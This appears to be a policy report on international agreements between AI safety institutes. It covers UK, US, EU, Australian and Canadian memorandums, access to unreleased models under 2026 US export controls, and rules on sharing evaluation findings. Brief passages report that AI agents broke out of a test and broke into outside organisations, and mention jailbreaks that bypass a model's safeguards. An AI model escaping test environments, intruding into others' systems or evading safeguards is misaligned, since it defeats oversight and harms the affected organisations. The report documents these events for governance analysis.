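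The Commission therefore may not sign a non-binding text without the Council's approval, at least when the text is like the Swiss one. How far the rule reaches is less certain. The Council's lawyers read it broadly in Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016). They concluded that the Commission also needs explicit approval to open talks, and that the rule applies to any text whose content involves the Union, whichever EU service signs it. On that reading, the EU AI Office would still need the Council's approval if it signed a memorandum in its own name. But the lawyers worked for the side that had won, and the Court had stressed that the amount and duration of the Swiss payments were essential parts of EU policy. A note between the AI Office and the US centre on how to format test results involves no comparable choice, so the Commission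 could argue that it falls outside the rule.

A promise to share findings about American models would be harder to present as routine, because those findings might matter for enforcing the AI Act. The AI Office can require a company to open its model for evaluation, but it may need approval from the member states' ministers to tell a foreign institute that it intends to cooperate, even in a non-binding document.

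### How Britain and the United States reached their 2024 memorandum

The first agreement between two AI safety institutes began as a political commitment to a formal partnership, which Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she described the signing five months later as the culmination of that commitment.

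Technical staff next had to work out what the institutes could usefully do together. There is no public record of how their drafts then moved through Washington, but the general rules indicate the likely route. The US Department of Commerce's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (1992) bars officials from negotiating an international agreement without permission from a senior officer of the department or the head of an agency such as NIST. The department's General Counsel must receive a draft or summary at least 60 days before signature and decide whether the text looks like a binding agreement. For a signature on 1 April 2024, the deadline was 1 February, only three months after the US centre was announced.

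The lawyers probably classified the memorandum as non-binding because it expressed intentions, in which case the State Department's role would have been advisory. If the General Counsel had considered it binding, the Commerce Department would have needed the State Department's authorisation to conclude it. Britain's science ministry could negotiate for itself without the Foreign Secretary's signature, though it would have had good reason to consult the Foreign Office and the intelligence agencies.

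Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, signed the agreement on 1 April in the United States. The British government published a summary the next day. Donelan informed Parliament on 16 April, in the kind of written statement that Malhotra later described. Parliament had no vote on the agreement before or after the signing.

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to do research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information across all their work "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

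Because of the last condition, if a developer gave the UK institute a model under a contract that kept the results confidential, the memorandum gave the US centre no claim to them. The published terms also included no money, deadline, or access to any unreleased model. The most concrete item was the joint test, which the Network's exercise on Llama 3.1 arguably delivered later that year.

In September 2025 the American and British governments revised their institutes' partnership through a wider technology memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) described this as strengthening and refocusing the partnership. The institutes would now share best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. This was closer to NIST's traditional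 work than the 2024 plan for a shared approach to testing. The change required no treaty amendment or approval from either legislature. When the White House asked developers a year later to withhold new models from British testers, the British government could appeal to the spirit of these agreements, but the published 2024 terms gave it no right to the models.

### Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada

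Britain's two agreements of 2026 resemble the American one in their aims, but the governments made them in different ways.

| Agreement | Who signed | Main content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US, April 2024 | Donelan and Raimondo, for their governments | Shared approach to evaluations, one joint test, research, information | Statements of intention |
| UK and Australia, May 2026 | Kanishka Narayan and Andrew Charlton, both ministers | Information on capabilities and risks, joint research, support for the Network, possible staff exchanges | Not stated in the published overview; probably non-binding |
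| UK and Canada, October 2026 | No signatory named | Security standards, information-sharing, regular technical exchanges | Not stated; worded as a joint political declaration |
| Australia and Canada, March 2026 | Senior officials, for their departments | Information, standards, research on measurement and risk reduction, staff exchanges | Expressly non-binding |

Ministers Narayan and Charlton signed the memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Australia was still establishing its institute at the time. The ministers could agree on a framework before the Australian institute was fully staffed, but they could not yet commit its staff to particular tests. The overview describes what the two countries "aim to" do and mentions no deadlines.

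The Canadian text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, renews a partnership from 2024 and is more ambitious about standards. The two governments plan to develop interoperable standards so that each can recognise good security practices, and to identify areas for common international standards later. They will also explore "coordinated evaluation activities", which could mean joint tests or just dividing up the work. They plan to use existing Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, which may be more useful than anything new in the text.

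The Australian and Canadian departments included more practical detail in their memorandum. They gave themselves 30 days to name the people in charge and 180 days to write a work plan. Each pays its own costs, neither may take a dispute to court, and either can leave with six months' notice. The memorandum does not authorise them to exchange classified information. Missing a deadline would have no legal consequence, though a named official would at least have to explain it.

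### Why France and the EU both have seats

France belongs to the Network twice, through INESIA and through the EU. In Seoul, the UK government listed three EU countries alongside the EU, but only France of the three joined the Network separately. The other 26 EU countries have only the seat they share through the EU.

The two seats reflect how the EU treaties divide responsibilities. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security, and both the Union and its members can run research programmes. French experts can therefore help a foreign institute study cyberattacks without asking the Commission. But the AI Act is EU law, so France cannot promise a foreign partner how the Commission will apply it.

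If the Network's members wanted to accept one another's safety tests, INESIA could agree to use a Japanese test result in its own research, but it could not make the AI Office accept that result as evidence that a company had complied with the Act. The Commission would have to agree to that, and it would need the Council's approval if the agreement's text amounted to a policy choice. France would then have a say through its ministers in the Council.

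This gives France more influence than other member states, but not an extra vote, since the Network has no known voting rule. If the Network began to take formal decisions, the double seat would matter more, and non-European members might object to Europe having two votes, or three if the new German institute joined.

### Agencies across borders and politics at home

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much officials can do abroad on their own. In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that a government does not always act as a single unit. They studied how parts of different governments deal directly with each other without close control by presidents or cabinets. Officials who face the same problem and meet regularly may begin to coordinate policy among themselves, and may even side with their foreign colleagues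 against another department at home.

Anne-Marie Slaughter extended this account in *A New World Order* (2004), arguing that networks of regulators, judges and legislators already do much of the governing across borders by exchanging information, helping one another enforce the law and bringing national rules closer together. Financial regulators, for example, use memorandums of understanding to help with one another's investigations.

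If this account fits AI safety institutes, their staff should start cooperating before ministers do and carry on when ministers lose interest or fall out. The day-to-day work fits this pattern fairly well. Two weeks after the 2024 signing, Donelan reported in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches. The US centre also kept working with the Network under a new president and helped complete its guidance in July 2026.

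The theory does much less to explain how the partnerships began. Raimondo promised one at the summit where the institutes were announced, and Australia's ministers signed before their institute was fully running. Much of this cooperation therefore followed political instructions, so it was hardly transgovernmental by Keohane and Nye's definition. Slaughter's financial regulators also had legal powers that most institutes lack. A regulator with these powers can obtain records from a local firm to help a foreign colleague, whereas the US centre cannot order OpenAI to do anything. The AI Office does have legal powers, but it has less freedom to sign agreements than any other member.

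Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) compares diplomacy to a game at two tables. At the international table, negotiators look for a deal with each other. At the domestic table, each must win over the people who can block the deal, who may include legislators, interest groups and other government agencies. Putnam called the deals that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". An agreement is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

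The UK institute and the US centre could, for example, consider five agreements: exchanging published research, testing a public model together, sharing results on unreleased models, guaranteeing each other early access, and accepting each other's results without repeating the tests. If British departments would accept the first four and American departments only the first two, the negotiators can agree only on the first two. If American negotiators guaranteed early access anyway, others in Washington could stop them from delivering it. Putnam called this kind of broken promise "involuntary defection" because the negotiators meant to keep it.

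Putnam's theory predicts that countries will promise less in agreements when more people can block them, and it explains the cautious wording of the 2024 memorandum well. It also suggests that the EU, where the Council may have to approve a text, will find it harder than Britain to make agreements. Britain's partnerships with the United States, Australia and Canada are consistent with this, but its close alliances with all three could alone explain them.

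Putnam's theory fits the approval process less well. Nobody had to ratify the 2024 memorandum. Congress would at most have received a copy afterwards, and there is little sign that voters or interest groups limited what Raimondo could sign. The White House, under a different president, later asked for AI models to be withheld from British testers, so domestic opponents had not defeated a negotiator. Putnam allowed for divisions inside government, so the White House and the security agencies could count as the domestic audience, but a definition that broad would let the theory explain almost any reversal afterwards and predict very little.

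A better test would be an agreement that officials wanted and ministers largely ignored. The memorandum between Australia and Canada comes closest, because officials signed it and its practical deadlines suit people who expect to work together. It supports Keohane and Nye only slightly, because Britain's agreements with Australia and the United States appear to be public only in summary, and their full texts may contain similar deadlines.

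## Access to unreleased models when another government objects

No published agreement between governments entitles an AI safety institute to access a foreign company's unreleased model. The UK institute gets such models directly from developers under voluntary agreements. The US government intervened in these arrangements in June 2026 and again in September.

### How a foreign institute gets a model

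If the UK institute wants to test an American developer's model before release, it needs the developer's consent, because no British law requires the developer to share anything. A general pledge may not be enough to secure access. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. Access has improved since then. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models.

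The two sides then arrange secure access. The model normally stays on the developer's computers, and the testers send it questions over a private connection. For a thorough test, they also need things that ordinary customers don't get, such as a version with weaker safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they were voluntarily working with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. A reluctant developer could offer much less, and the institute would learn less. The developer's government can also block access at this stage, because American export rules can treat a foreigner's use of a model as an export even if no copy leaves the country.

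The developer chooses the launch date, which limits how long a foreign institute can test the model before release. If launch is six weeks away and the developer's own government insists on testing alone for the first 30 days, the foreign institute has 12 days instead of the six weeks it would have had with immediate access. If the government's review overruns, the institute may have no time.

When testing ends, the institute tells the developer what weaknesses it found. The developer can fix them or release the model as it is. The testers will usually want to check any fixes, so the developer has to keep their access open. An export restriction at this stage could therefore still prevent them from finishing their work.

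### The April test of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company released it only to selected organisations. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement. The institute had tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and did so in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

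On 15 April two British ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The institute's test probably informed the warning, and it shows why a government might want its own results before a model spreads.

EU bodies also sought access but waited much longer. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, began testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 10 September, after what The Next Web described as months of talks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes Europe's difficulties partly to developers' reluctance to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. This cannot fully explain ENISA's wait, since ENISA does not enforce the AI Act.

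### The export controls of June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructing several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covers, after a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

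It also does not mention foreign governments. If the UK institute counted as a trusted partner, it would get a model after the Americans but possibly still before the public. Otherwise, it might have to wait for the launch.

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, while keeping Mythos 5 for vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

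Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. American officials, the UK institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, and none had found a method that worked broadly. An order against Fable nevertheless came three days after launch. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

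The UK institute already had access to the models when the order came. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been given both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the directive, as Anthropic described it, did not exempt allies, so it could have stopped any further British testing.

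Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a Telegraph report in which an anonymous source said Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries. The European Commission also objected, warning that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarized Financial Times reporting.

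On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes this group as American organisations. The department lifted the remaining controls for all countries on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The White House took a milder approach to OpenAI. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it asked the company to restrict the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists weaknesses the UK institute found, so the institute was still able to test the model. Restricting which customers can use a model therefore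 doesn't necessarily exclude foreign testers.

Anthropic also made four commitments to work more closely with the US government, including on evaluating models and accessing them before release, according to GovCon Wire. These commitments gave American agencies, but not foreign ones, a firmer claim to early access.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

In August the administration met technology companies to finalise its review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that the process would cover only closed models, which developers keep under their own control, and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. CNBC then reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary,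 according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to a set of American organisations. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the UK institute before launch, though this seems to conflict with what MPs found in 2024. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The restriction therefore extended beyond Britain. ENISA, which had just obtained Mythos 5, did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

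It is less clear who decided to leave out the UK institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit the model. Anthropic gave no reason, but wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. According to a government source quoted by the Financial Times, some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. If CNBC's report about partner lists was correct, Anthropic could not have added the UK institute without American approval.

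On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, both anonymous. A British official, also anonymous, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not respond to either outlet.

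The senior official said the government wanted to make American systems secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that Washington had treated every new frontier model this way. The concern is reasonable, because a model that can find thousands of software flaws is useful to attackers, and a government that sees it early can repair its own systems first. But this is a stronger reason for American agencies to start early than for British testers to wait until they finish. The UK institute might find a weakness in the safeguards that the Americans had missed, and fixing it would protect American users too.

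The policy also seems to have been less uniform, or at least less restrictive, than the official suggested. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quoted de Zoete's letter, which pointed out that the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. American agencies may have tested Astra first and then let OpenAI share it. If so, Britain could tolerate the policy, provided the Americans finished their tests quickly enough.

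It is also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Those models were already out when Politico published its report, so the institute could at most have lost its chance to test them before launch.

The British government avoided criticising Washington. It replied that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Two days before the report, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had met Trump in New York during a trip on which he argued for common global AI standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

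On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had changed its mind. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. But Google makes Gemini, the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not name the other models. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so Narayan did not have to say what access it had regained.

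In his speech, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, NDTV Profit reported. He also conceded that a country that relies on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in mid-November that the institute had regained access after 17 days. They appear to have counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The restriction may have lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, so Narayan's October statement cannot show whether the institute received it before launch.

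### Which American offices decided

| Date in 2026 | Decision | US office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US agencies to get up to 30 days' access first | The president | Published order |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Anthropic's public statement; confirmation by an unnamed US official |
| Reported 25 June | Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | White House | Anonymous source and a leaked OpenAI memo |
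| 26 June | Mythos 5 restored to some organisations | Commerce Department | Named spokesman and Anthropic |
| 30 June | All controls lifted | Commerce Department | Public statement by the Commerce Secretary |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 limited to American organisations | None confirmed | Anthropic confirmed the limit; British officials suspected an American request |
| Reported 24 September | Request that US agencies test new models first | Office of the National Cyber Director | Anonymous sources, including a US and a British official |
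| Reported 11 October | Request reversed | None named | Press report and a British minister's statement |

The public record is strongest for the export controls, which had legal force, and there is no comparable record of the September request. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X that he had relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In a letter of 30 June, he told the company that it no longer needed a licence to export the models (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

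The Commerce Department contains both the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and NIST, which houses the US centre. Yet the centre had little influence over the June decision. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the restricted model days before the order, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The magazine described the order as the result of a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

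The June executive order did not name the centre. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security were to design the framework for early access. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but neither NIST nor the centre was to decide which models the framework covered.

The centre can test models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that, besides the three agreements it signed in May, the centre had updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are voluntary, like the British agreements, but no foreign government is blocking the centre's access.

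This division of power complicated British lobbying, because the British had to lobby the Commerce Department in June and the White House in September. But a single American AI agency could have made the same decisions if the president wanted American agencies to see the models first.

### Would a power to compel testing have helped?

The loss of access to Mythos 5.1 revived an old argument in Britain about whether the law should require developers to submit their models for testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on voluntary submissions "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent", partly because the UK institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. Both comments appeared in The Next Web.

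The government had resisted such a power. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. She answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords complaining that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. On 4 September, after OpenAI agents had broken out of a test, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

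A British law requiring Anthropic to share its models would almost certainly have made no difference in June. Anthropic, an American company, would also have faced an American order forbidding it to share them, and it would have obeyed the American order. The institute had also already tested both models.

Whether the law covered Mythos 5.1 would have depended largely on how Parliament wrote it. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to nobody outside the United States, so a British law with the same scope would not have covered it. The European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act since August, yet ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September. This is only weak evidence against compulsory powers, because the AI Office holds those powers, not ENISA.

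Parliament could instead require companies that sell AI in Britain to submit every frontier model for testing, wherever they first release it, and fine those that refuse. Such a law might have helped in September. The National Cyber Director's office had reportedly made a request, and Trump's order had ruled out compulsory approval of new models. OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that complying with the request would break British law. The White House would then have had to give way or impose export controls, which it would have had to defend more openly.

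It had already shown in June that it was willing to impose them. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments could also have delayed its products in Britain until the American review ended, which would have left British businesses without the model and not helped the institute. Some in Washington would probably have seen the law as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

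Requiring developers by law to give access to their models might also reduce what they share willingly, a worry the Centre for Future Generations had about the EU AI Office. It is harder to make a company helpful by law than to make it provide access.

A legal power would have helped most with the problem MPs identified in 2024, when some developers had not provided their models even though no foreign government was known to be stopping them. In 2026, it would at best have strengthened Britain's position in negotiations with the American government, and those negotiations seem to have secured the October reversal without it.

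## What institutes may tell each other

An institute that has tested a model may not be free to tell another institute what it found. In their 2024 memorandum, the British and American institutes planned to share information only as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. The Network's members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. But according to UK AISI, the members left open how much to share when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

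### From methods to security flaws

Suppose the UK institute gives an unreleased American model a hundred programs, each with a known security flaw, and the model finds 45 of the flaws. The testers also discover a series of prompts that make the model ignore its safeguards. The Japanese institute then asks for everything the UK institute has learned.

The UK institute could easily explain its method and share the code that ran the test. It already publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations. It would be more reluctant to share the hundred programs, which would be useless as a test if they leaked into training data. The score of 45 is for an unreleased product, and the developer probably gave access on condition that such results stay confidential. The series of prompts is the most sensitive, since anyone who obtained it could misuse the model until the developer fixed it.

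| Information | Why an institute might hold it back | Rule most likely to block sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Techniques that bring out dangerous abilities can also help attackers | Usually none; classification if a security agency supplied the technique |
| Test code | It may reveal details of a developer's private systems | Usually none; a confidentiality agreement for those details |
| Question sets | Some questions and answers are dangerous, and leaked ones stop working as a test | Classification, for some questions on weapons or hacking |
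| Results on released models | Detailed results may point attackers to weaknesses | Usually none; a confidentiality agreement if the developer gave special access |
| Results on unreleased models | Competitors could learn what a developer is about to launch | Confidentiality agreement; trade-secret law |
| Security flaws | Attackers could use them before the developer repairs them | Confidentiality agreement; classification; a regulator's duties, if the EU AI Office holds the report |

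A confidentiality agreement is a contract, so the developer can waive it. An institute that breaks the agreement risks losing access to the developer's next model. Trade-secret law can apply even without a contract. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even a date can be sensitive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of an institute that wants to share when a company will start training a model.

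Governments classify information that could harm national security if it became public, and only people with security clearance may see it, even if a developer consents to sharing it more widely. A regulator such as the EU AI Office has legal duties to protect what companies tell it and to enforce the law.

Testers also have secrets to protect from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing protect them poorly. When the UK institute sends its hundred programs to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could in principle keep a copy. If the Japanese institute borrowed the programs to test another company's model, it would expose them to that company too. The UK institute would therefore have to trust both the Japanese institute and its arrangements with developers.

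### A proposal from 2025

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding what those two institutes should tell the Network. Both are in countries with leading AI developers and know things that other members cannot easily find out.

Thurnherr saw several reasons for institutes to share information. If they expect similar things from developers, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to countries with weak standards. Sharing would also reassure governments that depend on Britain and the United States to notice dangers early. Partners would contribute sooner if they could build on British and American research.

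The main risks of sharing are that companies will stop volunteering information if institutes pass it on, and that each new recipient makes a leak more likely. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more powerful. A criminal can use the same technique that a tester uses to bring out a model's dangerous ability.

Under the procedure, an institute first considers whether sharing the information would do any good. If so, it asks whether the information might belong to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, it shares the information. If either is yes, it withholds it from the Network, though it might still tell a close ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

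| Category | What it contains | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, test software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, detailed evaluation methods, risk forecasts, results on released models | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results on unreleased models, access to those models, companies' proprietary information, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Do not share with the Network by default |

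The institutes' actions since then fit the proposal for the least sensitive information. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Network completed its first shared guidance three months later.

The line between released and unreleased models has worked less well. Under Thurnherr's scheme, a test result moves from the most restricted category to the middle one when the developer launches the model. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so the model had no ordinary launch. The UK institute nevertheless published its results within days, and every Network member could read them at once. Publication can therefore be easier than a private exchange, if the developer accepts it and the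 report leaves out anything an attacker could use.

The procedure also treats the Network as a single recipient, although its members differ greatly. A finding that Britain could safely send to Canada might cause trouble if it also went to the EU AI Office, which can fine the developer. Thurnherr acknowledged that the categories were too broad and would need frequent revision, for example if the two institutes gained the power to demand information and so depended less on companies' goodwill. Thurnherr also warned that sharing too much could lead institutes to all rely on the same methods.

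### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends sharing as much as possible by default. The advice covers all evaluators, including companies and independent researchers. At a minimum, they should state why they ran a test, how they ran it, which model version and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

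The essay shows why a score alone is not enough to compare two models. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would probably score between 74% and 89% on similar questions. If another model scores 87, the difference may be due to chance. An institute that received only the two scores might wrongly conclude that the second model was more capable.

The Canadian institute would withhold three kinds of material from the public: dangerous question sets, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of each test set to keep it out of training data. Instead of releasing a dangerous question set, evaluators can describe how they made and checked it, and perhaps include some invented examples. Instead of the hundred programs, the UK institute could send Japan a description and a few similar programs written for the purpose.

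How much an evaluator discloses also depends on the recipient. The public gets the least detail, trusted bodies such as governments can get more, and developers may need full details of a weakness to repair it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute lists the Network's members among those who could receive, over a secure connection, methods for defeating safeguards. Thurnherr was more cautious and left the sharing of detailed evaluation methods to case-by-case decisions, because a leak could help criminals.

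The institutes' positions may partly explain the difference. Thurnherr wrote about two institutes with much information to give away, while Canada's probably has more to gain from other countries' openness. The Canadian advice also covers safety and scientific quality, but not the contracts and trade secrets that limit what an evaluator can share. A British tester who had promised a developer confidentiality could fully agree with the advice and still be unable to send Canada the result.

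### The regulator in the Network

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) argues that developers can share information freely with most institutes because those institutes have no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office is the exception. Suppose the UK institute finds a weak safeguard and tells the AI Office, and the Commission then investigates the developer. Next time, the developer might refuse the UK institute access or insist on a contract that forbids it to tell the EU.

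No public record shows a developer withholding anything from the British or American institute for this reason. The closest evidence concerns the EU's dealings with developers, and it is mixed. RUSI, a British defence think tank, said Europe waited so long for Mythos partly because developers were wary of the AI Office as a regulator.

Two press reports gave other causes and did not mention fear of enforcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, and that months of argument followed over its type and scope. American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reported that another issue was how much access Anthropic might gain to EU systems while officials used the model.

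OpenAI was more forthcoming. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that OpenAI was already sharing a cyber security model with the AI Office itself in May, less than three months before the office's enforcement powers began. The Commission was also prepared to use those powers to get Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that from August the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it. ENISA had its access within six weeks of the powers taking effect. The prospect of compulsion may have helped, though the timing alone is weak evidence.

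In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies had told other institutes more. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

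The requests covered external evaluation, among other subjects, so the AI Office might obtain the UK institute's findings from the developer even if the institute told nobody. A developer worried about this would gain little from the institute's promise of confidentiality, and might prefer to allow fewer outside tests.

### What the AI Act keeps confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The European Commission's *Recital 167* also mentions national security and classified information. A company cannot necessarily block disclosure by calling something a trade secret. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) treats trade secrecy as a conditional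 limit, with an authority weighing the claim.

These rules protect developers against leaks more than against enforcement. An official would break them by giving a developer's code to a competitor, but probably not by using a British report to open an investigation, because the recital includes effective implementation of the Act among the interests that confidentiality should protect.

The Act also restricts what the AI Office can send abroad. Paragraph 5 of the article, which DATUREX reproduces, allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have agreed to adequate confidentiality arrangements. The British, American and Japanese institutes are not regulators, so it is doubtful whether this provision covers them.

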